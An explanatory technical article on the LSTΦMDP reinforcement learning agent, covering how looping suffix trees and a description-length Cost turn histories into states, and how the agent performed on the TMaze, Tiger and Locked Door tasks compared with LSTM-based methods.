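# Feature Reinforcement Learning with Looping Suffix Trees

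## How ΦMDP turns an agent's history into states

LSTΦMDP is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It targets tasks in which the right action depends on something the agent observed long before. For example, a robot might read a room number at the entrance of a building and need it ten corridors later. *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) introduced the agent, building on ΦMDP, or feature reinforcement learning, a framework Hutter proposed in 2009. A ΦMDP agent condenses its entire history into one of a few states and picks its action based on that state alone. Daswani and colleagues added loops to the trees that condense the history.

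### Histories and hidden states

An agent and its environment take turns. In cycle t the environment supplies an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ, and the agent replies with an action aₜ. In chess the observation is the position on the board and the action is a move; the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the whole record up to the present:

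hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ … oₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁oₜrₜ

A policy is a rule that picks the next action. "Turn back at every wall" is a policy, if rarely a good one.

The agent should collect as much reward as it can over the long run, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return from time t is rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 8.1. The discounted value of a state under a policy is the average return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy.

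Finding a good policy is routine when the environment is a small Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Chess against an opponent with fixed habits is close to an MDP, though a large one, because how the pieces reached their current positions hardly matters. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can use a standard procedure called value iteration. The procedure starts with a value of 0 for every state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action offers, until the values stop changing.

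In most real problems, the agent can't observe the state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. The robot's true location changes as in an MDP, but the robot receives only observations, and one observation may fit several locations. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A policy that uses only the latest observation makes the robot act the same way in every place that looks the same, so the agent needs memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) still starts from the same definition and difficulty.

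Kaelbling and colleagues give the robot a belief state, a probability for each possible location, which it updates after every action and observation. To do this, the robot needs a map of the building and the error rates of its wheels and sensors. Without this information, an agent would have to learn the whole POMDP from experience, which Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) call extremely hard in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. A ΦMDP agent avoids this problem by constructing its own states from the history instead of trying to recover the true hidden states.

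The raw history is unsuitable as a state. It grows at every step, so no history ever occurs twice, as *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) points out. If each history were a state, an agent that learns by counting what followed each state would have at most one example per state.

### The cost of a map

A feature map φ assigns each history to one of a small number of states, sₜ = φ(hₜ). Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, gives several examples. For chess with a static opponent, φ can return the latest observation. For a moving object in classical physics, the last two positions are enough, because they also determine the velocity. For repeated trials of a drug with an unknown success rate, φ can keep running totals of the outcomes. In these examples, a person already knows which features matter. Hutter wanted the agent to work this out itself, so he needed a number,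 computable from the history alone, that measures how good a map is.

He proposed to choose the map under which the states and rewards, given the actions, have the shortest description. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics. A code can turn any regularity that a model captures into a saving of bits, so the model with the shortest total code, its own parameters included, is the one to prefer. The score is

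Cost(φ|h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

where CL, the code length, is a number of bits, and lower is better. The agent chose the actions itself, so they need no code. Observations do not appear at all, since they matter only through the states. CL(φ) is the length of a description of the map, and it favours the simpler of two maps that otherwise do equally well. An earlier version, which Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, set out a few months before, lacked this term, and Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, remark that it is normally a small constant that an implementation can ignore.

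To get the code length of the states, take one state s and one action a and gather all the visits at which the agent took a in s. If φ really produces an MDP, the successor states over those visits are independent draws from a single distribution, like rolls of a loaded die. For N visits the code takes

N · H + (|S| − 1)/2 · log N bits

Here H is the entropy of the successor frequencies (the average number of bits per draw), |S| is the number of states, and the logarithm has base 2. Encoding the successors takes N · H bits. The other term is for encoding the frequencies, only |S| − 1 of which are needed because the last one follows from the rest. Each frequency needs only about ½ log N bits, since N visits determine it only to within roughly 1/√N.

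Suppose there are three states and the agent has taken a in s eight times. If all eight visits led to the same successor, the entropy is 0 and the code length is (3 − 1)/2 · log 8 = 3 bits. If four led to one successor and four to another, each transition takes one bit, for a total of 8 + 3 = 11 bits. A split of six to two gives about 9.5 bits. Adding the code lengths for all state-action pairs gives CL(states | actions). The code for the rewards works the same way, but uses a separate count for each combination of state, action and next state, and replaces |S| with the number of possible rewards.

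Having too few or too many states raises the Cost. With a single state, the code for the state sequence has zero length, but the code for the rewards is long because the map discards everything that could help predict them. With a great many states, the rewards may be easy to predict, but the agent visits each state only a few times, and each state needs its own set of frequencies, which lengthens the code.

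Hutter works this out on a toy case. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and there is only one action. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last k observations, and since two observations fix the reward exactly, k = 2 ought to win. For 1,024 steps, with the reward code depending on the current state alone and CL(φ) at zero, his formulas give:

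| k | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Cost | Weighted Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,063 | 2,063 | 1,857 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,033 | 1,051 | 2,084 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,072 | 48 | 1,120 | 150 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,220 | 84 | 1,304 | 198 |

Using two observations gives the shortest code, and a third adds 184 bits with no benefit. The best map also depends on the length of the history. After only 16 steps, the same formulas give the one-state map a shorter code, at 38 bits against 40. The formulas leave out small constants, so a two-bit gap means little, but it is in the right direction, because a short history cannot justify many states.

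The last column of the table uses a variant from Nguyen and colleagues, who weight the two codes:

Costα(φ|h) = α · CL(states | actions) + (1 − α) · CL(rewards | states, actions)

with α between 0 and 1. (The looping-tree agent uses the same weights and adds CL(φ) at the end.) States are only a means of predicting reward, so Nguyen and colleagues set α to 0.1 in their experiments. They also shrank the charge for the frequencies to a tenth, so that a limited history could support a richer map. Their argument for a small α is that it widens the gap between good maps and bad ones and so speeds up the search. The toy case shows how. On the plain Cost, remembering one observation looks slightly worse than remembering none, and a search that lengthens the memory one observation at a time has to go uphill before it can come down. With α = 0.1 the route is downhill all the way to k = 2.

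Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2010 that the criterion is consistent, which roughly means that it settles on a correct map as the history grows. Daswani and colleagues say that, for suffix trees, the proof assumes a fixed policy and an ergodic environment, one in which long-run frequencies settle down wherever the agent starts. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so the proof does not cover how these agents run.

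### Suffix trees and CTΦMDP

The agent needs candidate maps for the Cost to rank. Nguyen and colleagues took theirs from suffix trees, which they call context trees.

A suffix tree maps a history to a state using the most recent observations. Each internal node has one branch for every possible observation. The path starts at the root, follows the branch for the most recent observation, then the branch for the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. That leaf is the state, and its name is the string of observations along the path in chronological order.

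One of Hutter's example trees, for the observations 0 and 1, has the leaves 0, 01, 011 and 111. In the history 001011, which leaves out actions and rewards, the latest two observations are both 1, so the tree continues to the one before them. That is a 0, which leads to the leaf 011. The first three observations are not used. The history 11101 needs only two branches to reach the leaf 01. No leaf's name is the ending of another's, so every sufficiently long history leads to exactly one leaf. The number of observations used depends on the context, ranging from one when the latest is 0 to three when the latest two are both 1.

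Small changes turn one tree into another. A split replaces a leaf with one new leaf for each possible earlier observation, so 01 becomes 001 and 101. A merge does the reverse, joining 011 and 111 into 11.

CTΦMDP is the agent that searches over such trees. Nguyen and colleagues called their own version GSΦA, and the name CTΦMDP comes from later papers. The agent begins with random actions (5,000 in the 2011 experiments) and looks for a tree with a low Cost on the resulting history. It then rewrites the history as a sequence of the tree's states, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the counts, and runs value iteration on the resulting MDP. To encourage exploration, each reward estimate includes one imaginary instance of the highest possible reward. The agent then acts and updates its values by Q-learning, which shifts the value of an action after each step towards the reward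 that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. It can add the new experience to its history and search again for a better tree.

There are too many trees to check them all. In the 2011 version, the levels of a tree alternate between branching on actions and branching on observations. With two actions and two observations, a formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives 5 trees up to depth 2, 677 up to depth 4, and about 210 billion up to depth 6, which covers only three steps into the past. The search is therefore random. Simulated annealing, the usual method, proposes a neighbouring tree and accepts it if the Cost falls, and sometimes even if the Cost rises, though less often as the search proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues used a related method, parallel tempering. They ran ten searches side by side, each with its own fixed tolerance for worse trees, and from time to time two adjacent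 searches swapped trees. A promising tree can then move to a search with a lower tolerance, which refines it, while a poor one moves to a search with a higher tolerance, which changes it more freely. Later papers from the group describe CTΦMDP with plain simulated annealing.

The 2011 search also considered only trees in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Hutter's tree meets this condition. From state 0, for example, an observation of 1 always leads to state 01. If 01 is split into 001 and 101, the tree no longer meets the condition, because state 0 does not specify the observation before the 0. Splitting 0 into 00 and 10 fixes this. The search made such repairs after every split or merge. Without this restriction, the leaves might not behave like the states of an MDP. The restriction also greatly reduces the number of trees to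 search.

In any suffix tree larger than a bare root, the state reveals the latest observation. Coding the states under this Cost therefore in effect codes the observations, whether or not they are relevant to reward. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) concede in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that the need to predict irrelevant features can produce maps much larger than necessary. A small α reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

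Long memory is harder because a suffix tree reaches an old event only through everything that came after it, so remembering an observation from n steps back takes a tree n levels deep. The tree's size depends on the observations in between. If they are always the same, one long path with short side branches is enough. With four possible observations and an event 50 steps back, such a tree has 151 leaves. If they vary at random between two values, the tree needs a separate path for every possible sequence of them, which makes 2¹⁹, or 524,288, paths for an event only 20 steps back. The agent has to learn the transitions of each resulting state from visits to that state. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) describes the same problem for fixed windows of the m latest observations, where the complexity of learning grows exponentially in m. The search also has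 little to guide it when the observations in between are noise, because each further split adds frequencies to the code and improves no prediction until the tree reaches the event.

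## Looping suffix trees and the search for a good one

Daswani and colleagues define a looping suffix tree as a suffix tree in which a leaf may loop back to one of its ancestors. Leaves without loops are states, as in an ordinary suffix tree. When the agent reaches a leaf with a loop, which is not a state, it returns to the ancestor and continues from there with the next older observation. The same few nodes can therefore cover any length of history, so the tree doesn't need a new level for each step back in time.

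### How the agent follows a loop

The paper's example has two observations, 0 and 1, and three states. If the latest observation is 0, the state is s₀. If it is 1, the path goes to an inner node A, which branches on the observation before. From A, a 1 leads to s₂ and a 0 leads to another inner node, B, which looks one observation further back. From B, a 0 leads to s₁, and a 1 leads to a leaf that loops back to A. The history 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 then gives these states:

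| Step | Observations used, newest first | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | s₀ |
| 2 | 0 | s₀ |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | s₁ |
| 4 | 1, 1 | s₂ |
| 5 | 0 | s₀ |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1, loop to A, 1 | s₂ |

In step 6 the agent reads 1, 0 and 1, which takes it from the root through A and B to the looping leaf. It then jumps back to A without using up an observation. The next older observation, the 1 from step 3, takes it from A to s₂.

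Daswani and colleagues write the three states as 0, 00(10)\*1 and 1(10)\*1, in chronological order. The star means the bracketed group may occur any number of times, including none, so 1(10)\*1 covers 11, 1101, 110101 and so on. An agent that has just seen a 1 goes back through alternating 0s and 1s until it finds the same observation twice in a row. Two 0s mean s₁ and two 1s mean s₂. The pair may lie any distance back, so no ordinary suffix tree of finite depth can cover every case.

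Sometimes there is no such pair. With the history 1, 0, 1 the agent runs out of observations before it reaches a state, and the definition assigns every such history to an extra state, the empty state. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix, taken literally, also returns the empty state for steps 1 and 3 above, because it checks whether the history has run out before it checks whether the agent has reached a state. The worked example follows the definition.)

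### The deterministic origin of the trees

Holmes and Isbell (2006), in *Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State*, introduced these trees for deterministic POMDPs, where the hidden state and the action determine both the next hidden state and the observation. Such an environment can still look random to an agent that cannot see the state. Holmes and Isbell proved that a finite looping tree can always capture the hidden state completely, so that an agent can predict the effect of every action without error. They also gave an algorithm that learns such a tree from a sufficient sample of experience.

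Holmes and Isbell's trees predict observations, not rewards. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) describes each node as standing for an action together with an observation, and each leaf as giving one definite prediction for every action. A single contrary example therefore shows that a leaf is wrong. This no longer works when outcomes are random. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time after one kind of history and 50% after another. Both kinds allow the same outcomes, so a test of which outcomes are possible would let a loop merge them, and the agent would lose the difference between 90% and 50%. Daswani and colleagues reject Holmes and Isbell's test because a loop can change the probabilities of transitions as well as which transitions are possible.

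The published description of the original algorithm also does not seem to be enough to reproduce it. Dickinson (2013), in *Finding hidden state*, a master's thesis at Washington State University, found the pseudocode ambiguous and had no reference code to compare it with. Dickinson wrote two versions, the later one with guidance from Holmes and Isbell. Both quickly learned to predict perfectly in the simplest environments, such as the two-state Flip. In the hardest, one version never became perfect and the other soon predicted the same result for every action. Dickinson could not be sure that either version matched the original, so these failures are only weak evidence against the theorem.

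Deterministic trees can still be used in a random world if we change what they predict. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* starts from a few questions that matter for the task, such as "if I flip this card, will I see the ace?" The history determines the probabilities of the answers even when it doesn't determine what happens next, so a looping tree can learn which list of probabilities applies. In a game of Three Card Monte, in which a dealer swaps three cards partly at random while the agent watches, there are only three lists, one for each position of the ace. Given enough data, the trees predicted them without error. But someone has to choose the questions, and the method has to estimate the lists from repeated histories before it can fit a tree. In the experiments, it searched for the lists only among short histories.

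### Judging a loop by its Cost

LSTΦMDP evaluates a loop by comparing the Cost of the tree with and without it, so it needs no special test for loops. A lower Cost favours the loop. A loop over irrelevant observations reduces the number of states and leaves the rewards as predictable as before, but a loop that hides something relevant makes the code for the rewards longer.

This comparison accounts for both the probabilities and the amount of evidence for them. Suppose a loop would merge two kinds of history, and a certain action brought a reward in 60% of cases after one kind and 50% after the other. With 100 cases of each, the reward formula gives about 204 bits for two separate codes and 202 for a joint one, so the loop does no harm. A ten-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of that size. With 1,000 cases of each, the separate codes take 1,981 bits and the joint one 1,991. Ignoring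 the weight α, the loop is now worthwhile only if it saves more than ten bits elsewhere.

Daswani and colleagues add that a probabilistic model can be useful even for a deterministic environment, since a small probabilistic tree sometimes describes it well enough. The deterministic method cannot handle even the simplest version of the TMaze, their main test, because each episode begins with a random signal, though nothing after that is random. The agent sees the signal (1 or 2) at the start of a corridor, then a 0 in each cell, then a 3 at the junction, where the signal determines which way to turn.

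### How much a loop saves

A looping tree for the TMaze branches on the latest observation. If that is a 3, the tree branches again on the observation before it. A 1 or a 2 then leads to a state that records the signal, a 3 leads to a separate state, and a 0 loops back to the node for 3. This loop lets the agent at the junction look back through the history, past all the 0s, to the signal.

Daswani and colleagues don't give node counts, but they can be worked out from the definitions. The ordinary tree for a 50-cell corridor has 151 leaves and takes 50 splits. Each split adds four nodes, so the tree has 201 nodes including the root. Even this tree is deep enough only if the agent walks straight to the junction, since any detour pushes the signal further into the past.

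The code length of the map measures part of the difference:

CL(φ) = nodes + 2 log(nodes) · loops

One bit per node is enough to record whether the node branches. Each loop also needs a start and an end, and naming one node out of the total takes log(nodes) bits. For a 50-cell corridor the formula gives:

| Tree | Nodes | Loops | States, without the empty state | CL(φ) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
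| Ordinary | 201 | 0 | 151 | 201 |
| Looping | 9 | 1 | 6 | 15.3 |

The code for the states shrinks by even more. If the agent has taken an action 100 times in some state, encoding the transition frequencies takes about 498 bits with 151 states and 17 with six. The code includes a term like this for every combination of state and action that the agent has tried.

The looping tree stays the same size however long the corridor is. If the corridor shows two different observations in random order, the tree needs one more loop and then has 11 nodes, seven states and a CL(φ) of about 25 bits.

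### The agent step by step

LSTΦMDP follows much the same cycle as CTΦMDP but searches over looping trees. It takes random actions at first, then searches for a tree, computes a policy and acts on it. The initial tree has depth one, so the state is simply the latest observation. Each search uses simulated annealing for at most 50 steps. Daswani and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how readily the search accepts worse trees, so that it accepted the first few candidates with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7. After each search, the agent adds a fictitious state to the resulting MDP and then runs value iteration. It follows the policy for 100 actions and searches again on the longer history. During exploration, it replaces the policy's choice with a random action 10% of the time.

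The fictitious state, which Daswani and colleagues call the "garden of Eden", encourages the agent to explore. It gives a high reward forever, and the agent's counts include one imaginary visit to it from every other state. An action the agent has never tried in a state therefore seems certain to lead there. After nine real attempts, the estimated probability of reaching it is 1/10, and after 99 it is 1/100. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, a reward of R at every step has a discounted total of 100R, so even a small probability can attract the agent. Value iteration propagates this expected reward back through the MDP, so the agent will cross several familiar states to reach an action it has rarely tried. As the counts grow, the real rewards come to dominate.

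### Four small moves

Hutter had left generating candidate maps and designing a smart random search for the best one as major open problems. Daswani and colleagues chose a simple search with four moves. Split and merge work as in ordinary trees, except that a merge requires all the sibling leaves to be states. The third move either loops a state to its parent, so that it stops being a state, or extends an existing loop one level closer to the root. The fourth move reverses the third by shortening a loop by one level, or by turning the leaf back into a state if the loop was only one level long.

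At each step the search picks one of the four moves at random. If the tree does not meet the conditions for a merge or a loop, the search usually makes a split instead. From the tree of depth one, a split is the only possible move. A new loop requires more than twice as many states as there are observations. In the TMaze, splitting the leaf for 3 raises the number of states from four to seven, which is not enough. The search must split again, to ten states, before it can add the loop over the 0s. It can then merge the unneeded leaves and arrive at the six-state tree. It may also stop at a larger tree that contains the six-state tree and works equally well for collecting reward.

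The moves are small because larger jumps failed in early experiments. Even one small move can change the Cost a great deal. Suppose the agent has turned left at the junction 100 times and was correct half the time. Without the signal, recording which turns succeeded takes about 100 bits. One loop over the 0s sorts all these turns by signal, which removes nearly all of those bits. Daswani and colleagues used the simplest form of annealing and suggest parallel tempering, which the 2011 agent used, as a possible improvement.

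### Difficulties that come with loops

The best tree may not fit the agent's history. Daswani and colleagues call a tree inconsistent with a history if it sends any part of that history to the empty state. If a TMaze history began in the middle of the corridor, for example, the agent would read back over the 0s from the first junction and find no signal, so the good tree would be inconsistent. They therefore provide a suitable beginning, which in the TMaze means that the first observation is the start of an episode. The search can then discard inconsistent trees and mark the nodes where a loop caused the inconsistency, so that it doesn't try that loop again. Holmes and Isbell's trees similarly make no prediction for a history that leads to no leaf, which typically happens when a sequence is missing from the training data. The Three Card Monte experiments handled this by using the longest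 recent part of the history that did occur in the training data.

Loops also make each candidate tree slower to evaluate. For every new tree, the agent has to convert its whole history of n steps into states again. With an ordinary tree of depth d, it looks back at most d observations at each step, which takes O(dn) time. With loops, it may have to look back to the beginning at every step, which takes O(n²) time in the worst case. For a history of 50,000 steps, the agent reads up to 2.5 million observations with an ordinary tree of depth 50, and up to about 1.25 billion with loops. The TMaze is far from the worst case, because the agent looks back only from the junction and stops at the latest signal.

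A possible remedy is to search only looping trees in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. The agent could then update its state without looking back, which would reduce the work to O(n). The six-state tree does not qualify, because a 3 may lead from state 0 to either of the two signal states. Daswani and colleagues left this restricted search to future work, but a closely related method already had the property. In *Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmud (2010) searched at random, using moves called "extend" and "loop", through finite automata in which the state, the action and the next observation always determine the next state. Even with faster updates, the agent would have to keep its full history. In a later thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, Daswani names this and the random search as the two major problems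 remaining in the framework.

*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Hutter and Sunehag, 2010) proves that the Cost is consistent for maps with bounded memory, in which a fixed number of recent observations always determines the state. The proof does not extend to looping trees. With bounded memory, every state transition corresponds to certain short strings in the history. In an ergodic environment the frequencies of these strings converge, as do the estimated probabilities. A map that predicts worse than the best one uses more bits per step on average, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to n, while the parameter penalty grows more slowly. Given finitely many candidates, the map with the lowest Cost is therefore one of the best from some point on. For an agent that chooses its own actions, the proof requires the frequency of each action in each state to converge, and it uses a variant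 of the Cost that codes only the rewards.

A looping tree can have unbounded memory. In the example with s₁ and s₂, two histories can both end in the observations 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 while one is in state s₁ and the other in s₂. The same can happen with any longer alternating string, so the step from strings to transitions fails. The argument therefore cannot rule out that the Cost picks bad looping trees, though this doesn't show that it does. Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee and rely on their experiments.

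Looping trees also differ from ordinary trees in how they can hide observations. The proof for ordinary trees excludes the bare root, which puts every history into one state. Hutter and Sunehag warn that the original Cost may favour a map with too few states when the observations cannot be recovered from the states. LSTΦMDP never returns to the bare root, because a merge requires more states than there are observations. However, a loop from a top-level leaf to the root can still hide an observation by making the agent skip it altogether. This is useful when the observation is irrelevant, and no ordinary tree can do it, but it also exposes the search to the risk of favouring too few states.

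*Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues, 2013) obtains a guarantee by a different route and lists looping suffix trees among the kinds of map the guarantee can cover. Its algorithm evaluates maps by the reward the agent collects with them and ignores code length. Over T steps, the algorithm loses reward of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with the best policy for any candidate map that produces a true MDP, so the loss per step shrinks slowly towards zero. The algorithm adds candidates in a fixed order, and the 400th joins only after about a million steps. The guarantee does not cover the six-state TMaze tree, which does not produce a true MDP because its state 0 covers every cell of the corridor, and the chance that the next step reaches the junction depends on which cell the agent is in.

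## The test environments and the results

Daswani and colleagues offer experiments rather than a proof. They use three tasks: the TMaze, which needs a long memory; Tiger, which needs only a short one; and Locked Door, which they introduce. They ran each experiment 50 times, except when comparing corridor lengths in the TMaze, where they did 10 runs per length.

### The protocol and the tasks

A run consists of epochs, each with one search for a tree and 100 actions. The agent chooses 10% of its actions at random but stops doing so before the end of the run, so the last epochs show what it has learned.

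| Task | α | Epochs | Initial random actions | Exploration ends at epoch | Garden-of-Eden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMaze, plain | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20 |
| TMaze, random variants | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Tiger | 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Locked Door | 0.1 or 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

For Locked Door, the paper has α = 0.1 in its text and 0.01 in its list of settings.

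In the TMaze, the correct turn at the junction pays 4 and every other step costs 0.1. In a corridor of length 50, a perfect agent takes 49 steps at −0.1 and then collects the 4, so its average reward per step is

(4 − 49 × 0.1)/50 = −0.018

An agent that never finds the goal averages a reward of −0.1. Daswani and colleagues used three variants of the task. In the simplest, the signal is always right and every cell of the corridor looks the same. The second shows one of two observations at random in each cell. The third does too, but its signal is right only 80% of the time.

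In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. It can open a door or listen, and listening correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues described, the reward is -1 for listening, 10 for finding the prize and -100 for finding the tiger. If the agent listens once and opens the door that seems safe, its average reward for opening it is -6.5. If it hears the tiger twice on the same side, it can be 97% sure, and the average reward for opening the other door rises to about 6.7. A memory of a few steps is therefore enough, so the task tests whether allowing loops does any harm when they aren't needed.

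Locked Door takes place in a room of 7 × 7 cells, with the door in the top-left corner and the key in the top-right. The agent starts just below the door and must fetch the key before it can leave. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the door with the key, −5 for bumping into a wall and −1 for every other step. The agent observes only which of the four sides of its cell are walls, so the 25 inner cells all look alike. Bumping into a wall, picking up the key and reaching the door each produce a distinct observation. The agent needs memory because the same observation can require opposite actions. Along the top wall, for example, it should go right before it has the key and left afterwards.

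The shortest route takes seven moves to the key and six more to the door, for a total reward of −2. If the agent then starts again from the same cell, a perfect policy averages about −0.15 per step. A policy that only avoids the walls averages −1.

### Results on the TMaze

In the plain TMaze of length 50, LSTΦMDP reached the optimum in all 50 runs once it stopped exploring. Daswani and colleagues then lengthened the corridor and compared the agent with two methods based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from step to step and learns when to store, use and forget it.

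Bakker introduced this maze about ten years earlier in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, along with RL-LSTM, an agent that uses an LSTM to estimate the values of actions. Wierstra, Foerster and colleagues later trained an LSTM to output action probabilities directly in *Solving Deep Memory POMDPs with Recurrent Policy Gradients*, adjusting it to make high-reward histories more likely. Daswani and colleagues also cite *Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks* (Szita, Gyenes and Lőrincz, 2006), which uses a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed at random values, so that only its outputs need training.

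For LSTΦMDP, a run counted as a success if the agent earned the optimal reward in at least the last 10 epochs.

| Method | Results by corridor length |
|---|---|
| LSTΦMDP | At most one failure in 10 runs at each length up to 100; four failures at 160 |
| Recurrent policy gradients | No failures up to 90; three in 10 runs at 100 |
| RL-LSTM | No failures up to 50; more and more from there to 70, the longest corridor tested |
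| Echo state networks | No success beyond 25 |
| CTΦMDP | No success beyond 5 |

At length 100, the difference in failures between LSTΦMDP and the policy gradients is small for so few runs. Even if LSTΦMDP had no failures, all three would fall to the policy gradients by chance about one time in ten. The methods differ far more in how much experience they used. LSTΦMDP took 50,000 steps at every length, while the policy gradients needed about 2 million at length 100, or 40 times as many.

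CTΦMDP uses the same Cost and much the same search, so comparing results with it shows how much the loops contribute. In the TMaze of length 50, it never moved beyond the smallest tree, whose four states record only the latest observation.

The random corridor made the task harder, although the optimum was still −0.018. Most runs reached it, but the average was slightly lower because some agents did not find the reward often enough. When the signal was also unreliable, the final average was −0.04178, compared with a stated optimum of −0.03404.

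That optimum does not fit the rules in the paper, which say that a wrong turn costs 0.1 and puts the agent back at the junction. An agent that could simply try the other side would lose only about one step per mistake and still average about −0.018. If a wrong turn ends the episode, as in Bakker's version, the best possible average is

(0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 − 49 × 0.1)/50 = −0.0344

This is so close to the published figure that the experiment probably used Bakker's rule. If the final average covers one epoch of all 50 runs, it comes from about 100 episodes. An average of −0.04178 would then mean about 71 correct turns, while a perfect agent would make about 80, give or take 4. The agent was close to the optimum but probably a little below it, and well above the 50 that guessing would give.

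### Tiger, Locked Door and run times

On Tiger, LSTΦMDP reached the optimal reward and performed almost identically to CTΦMDP. The larger space of trees did not hurt performance, but only after Daswani and colleagues lowered α to 0.01. A low α matters because what the agent hears is partly random and no tree can predict it fully. The code for the states therefore stays long unless a loop skips some of these observations. A higher α gives more weight to shortening that code, even if the agent needs the skipped observations to choose a door.

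On Locked Door, LSTΦMDP found a near-optimal policy in about half of the runs. CTΦMDP learned only to avoid the walls in 1,000 epochs. A loop lets the agent look back to when it picked up the key, however long ago that was. The published learning curve for LSTΦMDP includes only the near-optimal runs, so it doesn't show what to expect from a typical run.

Loops add little running time where the agent doesn't need them. An average run on Tiger took 11.49 seconds with LSTΦMDP and 11.27 with CTΦMDP. On the TMaze of length 50, the times were 216.93 and 38 seconds. The TMaze comparison exaggerates the time loops add, since CTΦMDP was fast partly because it failed. It stayed with its four-state tree and spent less time searching.

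### Why some runs fail

Most failures in the TMaze came from insufficient exploration, not from the search for a tree. In the failed runs on the plain version, the agent had never received the reward or had received it only once or twice.

A rough calculation shows why long corridors are difficult. Suppose one of the four actions moves the agent forward, one moves it back and the other two leave it in place. An agent that acts at random then needs on average about 5,000 steps to reach the junction of a 50-cell corridor, about 20,000 for 100 cells and about 51,000 for 160 cells, which is more than the entire run.

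The garden of Eden gives LSTΦMDP some direction, but all the cells of the plain corridor share one state, so the agent can tell which actions it hasn't tried but not which cells it hasn't visited. Each policy also lasts only one epoch. If the policy is to walk forward and 10% of the actions are random, the agent advances about 90 cells in an epoch. This is enough to cross most of the corridors up to length 100, but a corridor of 160 cells takes almost two epochs, and the policy may change between them.

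RL-LSTM explores more selectively. Bakker trained a second network to predict where the agent's value estimates would be most wrong, and the agent explored more there. The agent learned to explore little in the corridor and a lot at the junction, which Bakker considered crucial to its success.

An agent that rarely receives the reward also has little reason to change its tree. Suppose it has turned at the junction four times and was right twice. Remembering the signal would save about four bits, but the six-state looping tree takes about ten bits more to describe than the initial tree (15.3 against 5), and its extra states need their own transition frequencies. The initial tree therefore has the lower Cost. Its policy seldom reaches the goal, so the agent gathers little evidence for a better tree.

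Loops can make this problem worse. A loop that skips observations immediately shortens the code for the states, but if it makes rewards harder to predict, that becomes clear only after the agent has received enough of them. Daswani and colleagues describe the same problem in Tiger and Locked Door, where an agent with a bad policy rarely opens the door and so rarely sees what it is missing. They found that an agent that misses the reward early in a run is unlikely to find it later.

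### How fair was the comparison?

Daswani and colleagues copied the results for the LSTM methods from the original papers, so the conditions were not identical. In Bakker's maze, the agent lost 0.1 for standing still or turning the wrong way, but not for walking along the corridor. Bakker also counted a run as successful if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time while it was still exploring. Such an agent always turned correctly once it stopped taking random actions, so this criterion was probably about as strict as the one for LSTΦMDP.

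Other conditions helped LSTΦMDP. Daswani and colleagues tuned α, though only mildly, and started the history at the beginning of an episode. The plain corridor also suits a looping tree unusually well, because a single loop can skip all of it. A harder test would have been Bakker's noisy version, where two of the three inputs in the corridor are random real numbers between 0 and 1. This noise hardly affected RL-LSTM, but a looping tree needs a finite set of observations, so the numbers would first have to be sorted into categories.

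Daswani and colleagues also compared their agent with few alternatives. They did not run MC-AIXI-CTW, the AIXI approximation that Nguyen and colleagues had compared with the first ΦMDP agent. The TMaze results show that, in 2012, a small tree could solve long corridors with far less experience than the published LSTM agents, but better training might have improved those networks, so the results do not show that LSTMs in general are worse at such tasks. In his thesis, Daswani describes the TMaze results as the best then available.

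### Neural networks on T-mazes since 2012

Researchers still use short T-mazes to check whether an agent has any working memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes one with a corridor of length 10. *Decision Titan* (2026) uses a smaller one to test a transformer, a network that can refer directly to any input within a fixed window. The agent must remember the signal for six steps, but the window covers only five. A standard transformer fails, while a version with an added memory that keeps learning as the agent acts solves the task.

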